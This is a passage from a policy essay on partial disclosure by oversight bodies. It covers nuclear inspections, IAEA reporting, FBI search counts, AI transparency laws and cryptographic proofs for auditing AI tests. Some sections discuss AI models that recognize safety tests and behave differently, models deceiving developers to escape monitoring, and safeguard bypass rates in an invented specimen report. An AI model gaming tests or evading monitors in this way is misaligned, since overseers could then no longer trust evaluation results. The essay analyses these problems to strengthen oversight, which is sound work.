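Legislators, inspectors and judges may read an agency's secrets on the public's behalf, but most people see only what the agency publishes. The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which a few cleared people get the full detail, a wider group gets less, and everyone else gets a summary. An agency can publish partial information in several forms, and each form lets readers work out some things but not others.

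| Form | Example | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts** | The number of failed security tests in a year | How often something happens | How serious it was, or where it happened |
| **Anonymized summary** | An account of an accident at an unnamed laboratory | What went wrong and how the laboratory fixed it | Whether the same laboratory keeps having accidents |
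| **Redacted document** | An inspection report with a reason printed beside each gap | How much is missing, and on what grounds | Whether the grounds were good |
| **Delayed release** | The record of a meeting, five years later | What officials knew when they decided | Anything in time to change the decision |
| **Paired versions** | A secret report and a public one on the same subject | That a fuller version exists, and who received it | Whether the public version is fair |

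Anonymity gives little protection when few facilities fit the description. If a country has three laboratories that handle a dangerous virus, journalists who read about an accident at "a high-security laboratory" have only three places to check. The agency can make the account vaguer, but then readers learn less from it.

Redaction works best when readers can see every gap. American agencies answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) mark deletions with the legal exemption they rely on, so the requester knows whether to argue about trade secrets or privacy. Paired versions help in a different way, because officials separate out the secret material as they write rather than years later, as the NRC had to do with its Erwin documents.

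### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

A 2005 law requires the NRC to report to Congress every year, in classified and unclassified form, on exercises in which a mock attacking force tries to get past the guards at nuclear sites. The first report covered 2005. Nothing in the report for 2025 was classified, according to the NRC's covering letter of June 2026, but the agency still sent two documents: a public one and one with details of each finding, which it marked "Official Use Only", the label it once used to hide the Erwin spill.

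The public half of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how a security exercise works. Inspectors tour the site and play out attacks on a mock-up of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US special operations forces. The attackers use simulated weapons and explosives to try to "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One set of guards defends against them while the regular guards keep protecting the plant. Each site has an exercise every three years.

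In 2025 the NRC completed 33 exercises and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards stop the attackers from destroying a complete set of vital equipment but not from destroying part of it. In an ineffective one, the guards fail to carry out the site's approved defence. A reader can work out that the guards failed in about 6 per cent of the 2025 exercises, and that they failed eight times from 2018 to 2025, never more than twice in a year. With numbers this small, the rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 could easily be chance.

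A reader cannot find out which sites failed. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2008) asked what such a report could tell a Westchester County resident worried about the nearby Indian Point plant. The NRC now partly answers this by listing on its website whether each plant's security findings were "Green" (very low significance) or worse. But every ineffective exercise since 2018 led only to a Green finding, so someone who looks up a plant cannot tell whether its guards lost a mock battle or it had a minor lapse in access control. The NRC may have had good reasons for those grades, such as a narrow fault that the plant fixed the same day, but the public half of the report does not include them.

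The NRC could name a plant once the plant has fixed the weakness and passed a repeat exercise. This would tell the neighbours about the failure without helping anyone exploit the weakness.

The count of inspection findings is harder to interpret. The NRC recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024, which implies about 123 the year before. It also did fewer inspections, 162 instead of 180, partly because of a government shutdown. Findings per inspection still fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4, so the shutdown explains little of the fall. But in June 2025 the NRC had also told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items its procedures require. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have looked at less, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how many items they examined.

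Later counts may be harder still to compare. The NRC is cutting the direct effort in its reactor inspections by 38 per cent and changing how it documents findings of very low significance. Most of the changes take effect in July 2026. Of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025, 59 were of very low significance, so the total could drop steeply even if no plant changes its behaviour. The NRC also plans to stop running the mock attacks itself after 2028 and instead watch a single exercise that each company conducts.

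The NRC has become more open about fuel plants. In 2008 it put their results only in the restricted version, as Environmental Protection's *Nuclear Regulators Make Annual Security Report Available to Public* (2008) reported. It now publishes them, and for 2025 it listed six inspections and three violations, all concerning access control. There are only two such plants, at Erwin and Lynchburg, so readers can nearly tell which one was at fault. If the NRC can safely publish these figures, its case for hiding the names of power plants whose guards failed years ago looks weaker.

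### What the nuclear watchdog tells governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It shares more of its inspectors' findings with governments than with the public. Each year its staff give the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, a Safeguards Implementation Report on how the checks went. The Board then releases a short public statement with some background, but the full report normally stays with governments.

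The public statement consists largely of conclusions and counts. For 2024, the IAEA reported on 190 countries, of which 137 had accepted an "additional protocol" that gives inspectors wider access. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of the 137 remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The agency may reach this weaker conclusion without suspecting wrongdoing, because it has not finished looking for undeclared material. But a reader cannot tell whether a country's evaluation is merely unfinished or the country is obstructing inspectors.

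In June 2013 somebody leaked the full report for 2012, which let outsiders compare it with the public version. *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Goldschmidt, 2013) describes details the public did not normally see. Twenty-two countries had filed none of the declarations that their additional protocols required that year, and 16 of them had never filed even their first. Brazil had sent more than 180 accounting reports over 40 days late, and Thailand had sent 81 per cent of its reports that late. Seventy-one countries had not answered the agency's questions on time.

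Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, cared more about another passage, on several countries that had delayed inspectors, restricted their work or refused to let them take environmental samples. He considered such obstruction the best sign that a country is hiding something, because inspectors had met it in every recent case of a country later found in violation. The agency had named countries that were late with paperwork, but it had not named the ones that obstructed inspectors, even to governments.

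Some of this secrecy has a purpose. Countries share information about their nuclear plants partly because they expect the agency to protect it, and they may ask it to keep particular facts confidential. But that hardly justifies hiding how many reports arrived late. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting*, a paper for nuclear material managers, criticizes the full reports for no longer showing whether inspectors met their minimum goals for how much to verify at each facility and how promptly. Without this information, governments cannot easily check how the stated problems affected the conclusions.

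The IAEA has a poor record of releasing documents after a delay. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015), found that its Board had decided in 1996 to release most of its documents after two years, but had never published the decision, so nobody outside could hold the agency to it. The staff proposal behind the decision exempted the Safeguards Implementation Report. By 2015 the Board had released very little, and researchers could read some of its old meeting records in American archives but not in Vienna.

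The IAEA's reports on Iran are more open. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) went to governments on 4 June, marked "For official use only". The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) quoted the report the same day, and the IAEA's Board released it six days later. The only effect of the restriction was that most people read the excerpts chosen by a news agency before they could read the original.

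The Iran report is also a good model of how to admit ignorance. After Israeli and American attacks in June 2025, inspectors lost access to Iran's enrichment plants. The agency gave its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, which was 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. That total included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. It then stated that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile".

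### Counting FBI searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can find by searching for an American's name, phone number or email address. The law originally exempted the FBI from publishing how often it ran these searches. The director of national intelligence declassified the figures anyway, and the government has published them starting with its report on 2021. The latest figures are in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

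| Year to end of November | FBI searches for Americans' data | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 2,964,643 (3,394,053 with duplicates) | One hacking investigation accounted for about 1.9 million |
| **2022** | 119,383 (204,090 with duplicates) | New software settings and approval rules took hold |
| **2023** | 57,094 | The FBI tightened training and discipline |
| **2024** | 5,518 | A new law restricted searches from April |
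| **2025** | 7,413 | The new law applied all year |

A change in counting explains only a little of the fall. The FBI included duplicates in the 2021 figure it first published, but later counted each search term only once, however many times staff used it, so the original 2021 figure is not comparable with the one for 2022. Counted the same way in both years, the total still fell by 96 per cent. The hacking investigation, in which the FBI was mostly looking for possible victims, inflated the 2021 figure, but without that investigation the fall would still have been well over 80 per cent.

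Even the corrected figures count search terms rather than people. One person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI can also run many searches together in a "batch job". If one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, its system counts all 50 as searches for Americans.

Some published search counts may also be too low. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that an FBI tool had let staff filter collected messages by participant, and that the FBI had not recorded these uses as searches.

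Publication alone cannot have caused the first and largest part of the fall. In mid-2021 the FBI changed its software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, and it began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches. The public did not see any figures until April 2022. The next steep fall came with the law of April 2024, which banned most searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes and made several of the FBI's own rules compulsory. In the previous year's report, officials also credited the new law and controls, not publication, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*.

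The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also publish counts of the terms they use to search for Americans in the contents of Section 702 messages. Their combined total rose from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, while the FBI's fell sharply. The comparison is rough because the agencies have different jobs, but if publication alone discouraged searches, their total probably would not have doubled. Publication probably had its main effect through Congress, which was deciding whether to renew Section 702 and now had a number in the millions to debate. Nobody can measure that effect, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the number.

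Officials chose a flattering comparison for the latest figures. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* correctly reports that FBI searches of Section 702 data fell by 94 per cent from 2022 to 2025, but they rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI's longer report calls a slight increase. ODNI's other figures suggest that the rise did not come from having more data to search. The FBI received data on 3.67 per cent of Section 702 targets in 2024 and 3.02 per cent in 2025. Multiplying those shares by the total number of targets gives roughly 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025.

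For 2025 the FBI also had to estimate why it made the searches. About 786 of the 7,413 search terms were mainly meant to protect the person concerned, and 3,934 belonged to people under investigation. About 2,700 were in neither group, although the FBI started recording purposes a month into the period. This breakdown is more useful than the total because civil libertarians might welcome a fall in searches for suspects, while a fall in searches for victims could mean that the FBI warned fewer people that hackers were targeting them.

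### Three laws on AI secrets

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to do the reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 describes how developers of the riskiest ones can comply.

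| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What large developers publish** | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks |
| **What they may leave out** | Whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Similar material | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
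| **What officials get in confidence** | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Incident reports | Under the code, the full framework and model report, as well as incident reports |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Public summary of incidents** | Yearly from 2027, anonymized | A yearly report from a new state office | None required |

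California has the most careful rule on redaction. A developer that removes something must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general could later compare the full text with the published version, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the developer does not have to send the full text to the state when it publishes, and the law gives outsiders no way to appeal a redaction. The state could improve the rule by having an independent reviewer read a random sample of the redactions each year and publish how many were unjustified.

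The European approach gives officials more information and the public less. Developers who follow the code give the EU's AI Office their full model report by the time a model goes on the market, removing only what national security laws require them to remove. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations. European regulators should therefore be better able than Californian ones to notice a misleading report, but the public has to rely on them to say so.

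California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public may see only a yearly summary, in which the state's emergency services office must combine the incidents and remove names. Only a handful of companies are large enough for all of the reporting law's duties to apply, so the office faces the same problem as the NRC with its two fuel plants. To keep people from guessing which company had an incident, the office may have to describe it so vaguely that they learn almost nothing.

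A low total could also mislead, because the law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California could truthfully report no incidents in a year when several models had deceived their testers. The office should therefore print the definition beside the total and say how many reports it received that did not meet the definition.

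### What the UK institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute, which a minister created in 2023, has no such law behind it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, change it or delay its release. The institute also has no duty to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access.

The institute nevertheless publishes a good deal. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes how models had improved since the institute began testing them. Some could complete cybersecurity tasks that normally need an expert with ten years' experience, and success rates had passed 60 per cent on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. The report mostly covers trends rather than grading named products, so a reader can infer how fast the technology is moving, but not which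 company's model failed a test or whether the company fixed the problem. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, so that outsiders can check some of its methods on models they can use.

Other findings reach the public through the companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic listed, in documents about their new models, several vulnerabilities that the institute had found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. These documents name the model, which the trends report mostly does not do, but the developer writes them.

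The institute has said since 2024 that it will keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and will withhold results that are commercially sensitive or bear on national security. These grounds are sensible, but they come from the institute's own policy, which it can change without asking Parliament. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the institute's department, with exemptions for national security and commercial interests. A short statute could require the institute to publish how many models it asked to test, how many it tested before release, and how many developers refused, without revealing any test questions.

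### How accurate reports mislead

Suppose an agency tests 20 models, finds serious faults in eight, and publishes reports only on the other 12. Even if every report were true, the public would have a badly wrong picture of the industry. The same thing can happen when developers choose which government findings to mention, or when a government stops publishing altogether, as the US administration did with its AI testing centre's assessments in June 2026.

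Medicine has partly solved the problem of unreported trials by making researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. The public can then see which trials were never reported. A safety agency could keep a similar register, numbering each test on the day it begins and later recording how it ended. If the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret, the register can list "test 14" and add the model's name at release.

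Even a complete record is misleading if the company behaved differently because it knew about the test. Nuclear plants must know when a mock attack is coming because they have to provide a second set of guards. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes an exercise where information about the planned scenario was not properly protected beforehand, so the guards may have performed better than they otherwise would have.

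In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Publishing the full laboratory results would only have misled more people. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

### Whether disclosure stops working on capable AI

AI models can do something similar without anyone programming them to. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognized safety tests with almost 80 per cent accuracy, and warns that models can change their behaviour when they recognize a test. Rost argues that disclosure becomes less effective as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer, because someone with every file about a model may still be unable to predict what it will do outside a test.

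The argument rests on a comparison of six arrangements. Rost asked the same six questions of each, such as whether anyone can correct the system and whether the people affected can challenge decisions, and rated the answers from "strong" to "failing". The comparison also produced six kinds of opacity, each with an example:

- A company keeps a simple tool secret, as with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending.
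- A regulator has too much to review, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its more than 1,250 authorized AI medical devices.
- Technical committees turn legal words such as "fairness" into standards that few people can follow, as in the EU.
- Inspectors lack anything physical to measure. The IAEA can count centrifuges, but no test can prove that a model lacks an ability.
- The system detects the test and changes its behaviour, a problem that the UK institute faces.
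- The developer sets the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results, as under AI companies' voluntary commitments.

Forcing the company to publish would solve the problem with COMPAS, because any statistician could then assess the program. Rost thinks disclosure fails in the last two cases, because the system or its developer can respond to the disclosure or control what it means.

The ratings give only weak support to the claim about capability. Leaving out the IAEA, which Rost uses only as an analogy, the number of questions rated "strained" or "failing" was three for sentencing tools, one for the FDA, three for the EU, four for the UK institute and six for voluntary commitments. The count does not rise steadily, and most of the increase comes from the last case. That case also has the weakest institutions, so weak rules could explain its score as well as capable models could. Rost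 acknowledges this and notes that one person did all the rating. The paper is also inconsistent about the lack of anything physical to measure. Rost says in one place that better arrangements could ease this problem and in another that disclosure cannot solve it.

Rost's narrower suggestion is more convincing. The boundary may depend on whether a system adapts to being overseen rather than on how capable it is. A powerful climate model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so publishing its workings should still help people to check it. Volkswagen's software was not AI and was very simple, yet it defeated official tests for years, which suggests that gaming a test does not require great ability. The case also shows that overseers can recover by measuring behaviour in a way that the system does not detect as a test. That will be harder with a model that is good at detecting tests,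 and Rost is right that more documents from the same tests would not help.

Voluntary commitments fail because no outsider has authority over the developer. A legislature can create that authority regardless of the model's abilities, and laws such as SB 53 have begun to do so.

The public can also learn about the overseer from disclosure, and this information is just as useful when the model is clever. It includes whether the agency got access to the model, how long it had, whether managers overruled the testers and what happened after a failure. An agency that oversees adaptive systems should therefore publish more about its own conduct and claim less about what its tests prove. It should also report signs that a model recognized the tests, so that readers know how far to discount a good result. Cryptographic methods may eventually let outsiders confirm some of these statements without seeing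 the secret records.

### A specimen report

An AI testing agency could put most of this on one page. The model, the companies and the figures below are invented.

| **Public report on test 14 of 2028** | |
|---|---|
| **Model** | Heron 3, made by Example Labs. Tested 6–24 March and released to the public 12 April. |
| **Access** | The developer supplied the version it planned to release and one without safeguards. It refused to supply training records. |
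| **Tests** | Nine planned and eight completed. The agency ran out of time for the ninth, on tasks lasting more than a week. |
| **Dangerous biology** | Below the published limit. |
| **Cyberattacks** | Above the published limit at first, and below it after the developer made changes. |
| **Safeguards** | Testers got past them in 12 of 400 attempts before the changes, and in 2 of 400 afterwards. |
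| **Signs of performing for the test** | The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 31 per cent of records. It broke rules in 1 of 200 obvious tests and in 6 of 200 disguised as ordinary work. Its true rate may be higher. |
| **What the agency does not know** | Whether the model has dangerous abilities that the testers failed to bring out, and how it behaves on very long tasks. |
| **Decision** | No objection to release, by four votes to one. The dissenting reviewer wanted the ninth test completed first. |
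| **Withheld** | Two passages on getting past safeguards, until the developer fixes the flaw or 11 July, when the agency will publish everything but the exact method. One passage on laboratory methods, with a review every year. One trade secret, with a review in March 2030. |
| **Who has read the full report** | The cleared subcommittee, on 3 April. The inspector general compared it with this page and found one omission, which the agency has corrected. |
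| **All tests this year** | Fourteen begun: 11 finished, two still running, and one stopped when the developer withdrew its model. One other developer refused a test. Of the 11 models, seven met every limit at first, three did so after changes, and one has not been released. |
| **Changes since last year** | The agency made its cyberattack test harder in January, so readers should not compare those results with results from 2027. |

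## Proving that secret rules were followed

A reader of the specimen report on Heron 3 cannot see the test questions or the model's answers. A sceptic might suspect that the agency rewrote its tests after seeing the model, graded a favoured developer leniently, or tested a different model from the one on sale. So far, the sceptic has had to trust the agency or the few cleared people who read the full report. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, lets outsiders check some of these points without seeing the questions. The methods differ greatly in cost and in whom the sceptic still has to trust.

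### Four tools

A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint of a document. The agency makes it by running the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and as far as anyone knows, nobody can find another document that gives the same string. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. Everyone can see that the envelope exists, and when the agency releases the document, anyone can rerun the formula and check whether the strings match.

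The agency must add a long random number to the document before it makes the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the document held only a pass mark between 1 and 100, anyone could fingerprint all 100 possibilities and see which one matched.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Many modern versions replace the rounds with one computer file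 that anyone can check. The statement can be about the contents of sealed envelopes, such as "the score in envelope B is below the limit in envelope A".

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing it to one another. Suppose three laboratories want to publish their total number of accidents. Each laboratory splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others.

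| | Piece held by lab A | Piece held by lab B | Piece held by lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A's 4 accidents** | 31 | −12 | −15 |
| **Lab B's 0 accidents** | 8 | 5 | −13 |
| **Lab C's 2 accidents** | −20 | 9 | 13 |
| **Sum that each lab announces** | 19 | 2 | −15 |

The three sums add up to 6, the true total, and no laboratory has seen another's number. But joint computation doesn't prevent anyone from inferring the data from the result. If A and B tell each other how many accidents they had, they can subtract both numbers from the total to get C's.

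The last tool is secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a closed-off area whose memory even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement, called an attestation, with a secret key that outsiders cannot extract. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can then conclude that the exact program ran and produced the given result.

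### Secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents the most fully worked-out design for a public body. American law enforcement agencies use court orders to get emails and other data from technology companies. Judges often seal these orders, keeping them secret for a time, and forbid the companies to tell the customer. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such requests, complained that courts forgot to unseal orders and that hardly anyone had both the knowledge and the incentive to appeal. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing its general subject and the date its seal expires.

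Frankle and colleagues replaced the paper sheet with a public ledger, a list that participants can add to but not edit:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with at least the date when the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It hands over the data and posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
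4. Anyone can check the proofs. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can confirm that the order is the one she sealed.

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, forged orders would have had no matching commitment from a judge.

The design also produces national statistics. Each judge splits her figures into 12 pieces and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts, which together calculate the total. Her figures stay secret as long as at least one of the courts is honest and has not been hacked.

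| Task | Scale | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| **Create a proof** | From the simplest to the most complex tried | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| **Check that two commitments have the same contents** | One pair | A few thousandths of a second |
| **Check that a commitment matches one of many** | 1,000 possible matches | About a third of a second |
| **Add up totals, with every judge's computer taking an equal part** | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
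| **Add up totals, with 12 appeals courts doing the work** | 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |
| **Count the judges above some threshold, with 12 courts** | Nearly 250 judges | Tens of minutes |

These times are short enough for statistics that courts publish once or twice a year. But Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one computer with random data, so the times don't include delays from slow connections or judges who forget to log in. The proofs they timed are also simpler than those in the design. They show, for example, that the email address in a request matches the one in an order. Proving that a company sent nothing beyond an order's terms would take a more complex program.

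Even a sealed posting can reveal information. In a district with few orders, a criminal gang might take a single new posting as a warning. The design therefore allows a court to post under the name of a larger group of courts, and lets an agency prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which. A safety agency that oversees three laboratories cannot conceal a posting among so many others. It could delay its postings or combine them, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the dates.

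### Secret formulas

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) applies similar tools to decisions made by computers, such as which taxpayers to audit or who gets a visa. A tax office cannot publish its formula for choosing whom to audit, because cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to the formula in advance, and then prove that each selection came from that formula and the data on the taxpayer's return. The public learns that everyone faced the same formula and that nobody changed it to target a rival or spare a friend.

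A nuclear regulator could choose sites for surprise inspections this way. If the choice is partly random, the regulator must not control the random numbers, because an official could otherwise keep drawing until a particular site came up. The method suits rules that a computer can apply from start to finish. No program can yet prove that an inspector was right to find a company's excuse reasonable, but a commitment can prove that she wrote down her reasons before hearing from her manager.

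### Sealing a test before seeing the model

An AI testing agency can get much of the benefit from commitments alone, which cost almost nothing. Before it receives a model, the agency puts the test questions, grading instructions and pass mark in a numbered file and publishes the file's fingerprint. If it has already published the pass mark, as it usually should, it seals only the rest. After the test, it seals the model's answers, the grades and the decision the same way. At the end of the year, an auditor with security clearance chooses decisions at random, and the agency opens those files to her. She recomputes the fingerprints, checks each decision against the sealed rules and publishes the number of violations.

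The agency could still cheat. It might seal two files with different pass marks for the same test and later open the more convenient one. Each test must therefore have only one file, and the auditor must account for every posted fingerprint. The agency might also guess which decisions the auditor will choose, so she should draw them after it has posted everything, using numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a public lottery. If the agency has lost a file, she should count that as a violation.

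How much an auditor learns from a sample of files depends on how many decisions the agency made. Suppose it made many thousands, 5 per cent of them broke the rules, and she opens 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are proper is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Sixty clean files would not show that the agency never broke its rules. If 1 per cent of its decisions broke them, she would have only about a 45 per cent chance of finding a violation, and she would have to open about 300 files to raise that to 95 per cent.

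Suppose the agency makes only 12 decisions in a year and one of them breaks the rules. A reviewer who checks three at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. Checking six raises the chance to 50 per cent, and checking 11 raises it to only 92 per cent.

An agency with only 12 cases should let the auditor read all of them. Reading 12 files instead of three is little extra work, and a sample of three could miss the one bad decision that lets a dangerous model onto the market. Sampling is still useful within each case, because a single test may produce thousands of graded answers. The auditor can regrade 60 random answers from each test. An auditor of a nuclear regulator could sample the regulator's thousands of routine findings and read every licensing decision.

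### Proving which model took the test

The auditor can confirm that the agency graded the answers properly, but not that they came from the model the developer now sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses secure hardware to link the test results to that model. The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them to a closed-off area of the hardware that neither can look into. The hardware runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement containing fingerprints of the model and the test. If the developer later serves customers from similar hardware, those customers can check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the tested model.

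The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about 110 times as long. Most of the gap arose because the secure hardware had no graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version with one might cost only about five times as much as normal.

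A safety agency should worry more that the model had to be compressed to fit. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, but a compressed model might fail to show a dangerous ability that the full model has. Buyers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Larger companies are now trying the approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in "cryptographically secure environments".

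Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Solberg built a similar system in *Sable* (2026) for models whose weights (the parameters learned in training) are already public. Solberg reports that FlashProve has handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. A few years ago, such proofs were slow and worked only for much smaller models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

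| Method | Model | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure hardware**, by Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times an ordinary graphics processor | Users must trust the chip's manufacturer |
| **Sable**, by Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time, or 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | About 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights |
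| **FlashProve**, by Anthropic | About 400 billion parameters | Roughly 70 to 95 times normal processing | Each proof covers one token unless the user asks for more |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the range for FlashProve. Multiples like these would ruin a company serving millions of customers, but an agency could often afford them. At Sable's rates, proving 1,000 test answers of about 4,000 tokens each would cost about $64 and take one graphics processor 26 hours. Tests in which a model works for days on a single task would cost far more.

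AI models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary from one run to the next, so Sable and FlashProve prove the results of a version that uses only whole numbers. Companies don't normally sell that version, and unless they do, the proof doesn't cover the product itself. The whole-number version of Sable's main test model chose the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions.

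Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by leaving the normal model running and checking random pieces of its work. As in an auditor's sample, if a fraction σ of the work is bad and the system checks *k* pieces, it detects the cheating with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^*k*. At the default setting, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the work, measured by computation, is bad. It would cover a cheaper model substituted for a whole response, but not one used for 49 per cent of the tokens. Song estimates that lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would make each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

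An agency with a legal right to enter a developer's data centre can use a cheaper method: fingerprint the model on the day of the test, then send an inspector unannounced to fingerprint the one customers are using. This shows only what was running on the day of the visit, but it works for a model of any size. The cryptographic methods are most useful when the agency has no such right, or when a foreign government would not believe the inspector.

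### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that an agency applied its rule, but not that the rule was wise. The proof would be valid even if the pass mark were so lenient that a dangerous model could meet it.

A proof also cannot show that the data were true. The judges who approved the NSA's phone-record programme relied on an inaccurate description, and a ledger would still have recorded their approvals accurately. Secure hardware could have certified Volkswagen's misleading laboratory results as authentic, and it could also certify the results of an AI model that behaves well only when tested.

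Unrecorded events are the hardest problem to solve. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot force people to log what they do. If a law enforcement agency sends a company one request and posts a different one to the ledger, the company can notice and tell the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing, and outsiders will see a ledger with no errors. The only safeguard then is that a judge might ask for the missing records if the case comes to trial.

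A safety agency cannot rely on a trial, so it should have people with different interests record the same event. The developer could post its own fingerprint when it hands over a model, and the inspector general could compare the number of tests on the ledger with the agency's computing bills. To hide a test, the agency would then need the developer's help and a false set of accounts.

Proofs of compliance could also make secret law look more respectable than it is. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park designed a way for officials to prove that they followed a law that the public cannot read. The paper begins with a passage from Kafka, whose narrator is sure that the nobles apply their secret laws scrupulously but still finds it an "extremely painful thing to be ruled by laws that one does not know". A proof would confirm that the nobles follow the laws, but the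 narrator still wouldn't know what the laws are. An agency should never use such a system as a reason to withhold a rule that it could publish.

### Trusting a proof one cannot follow

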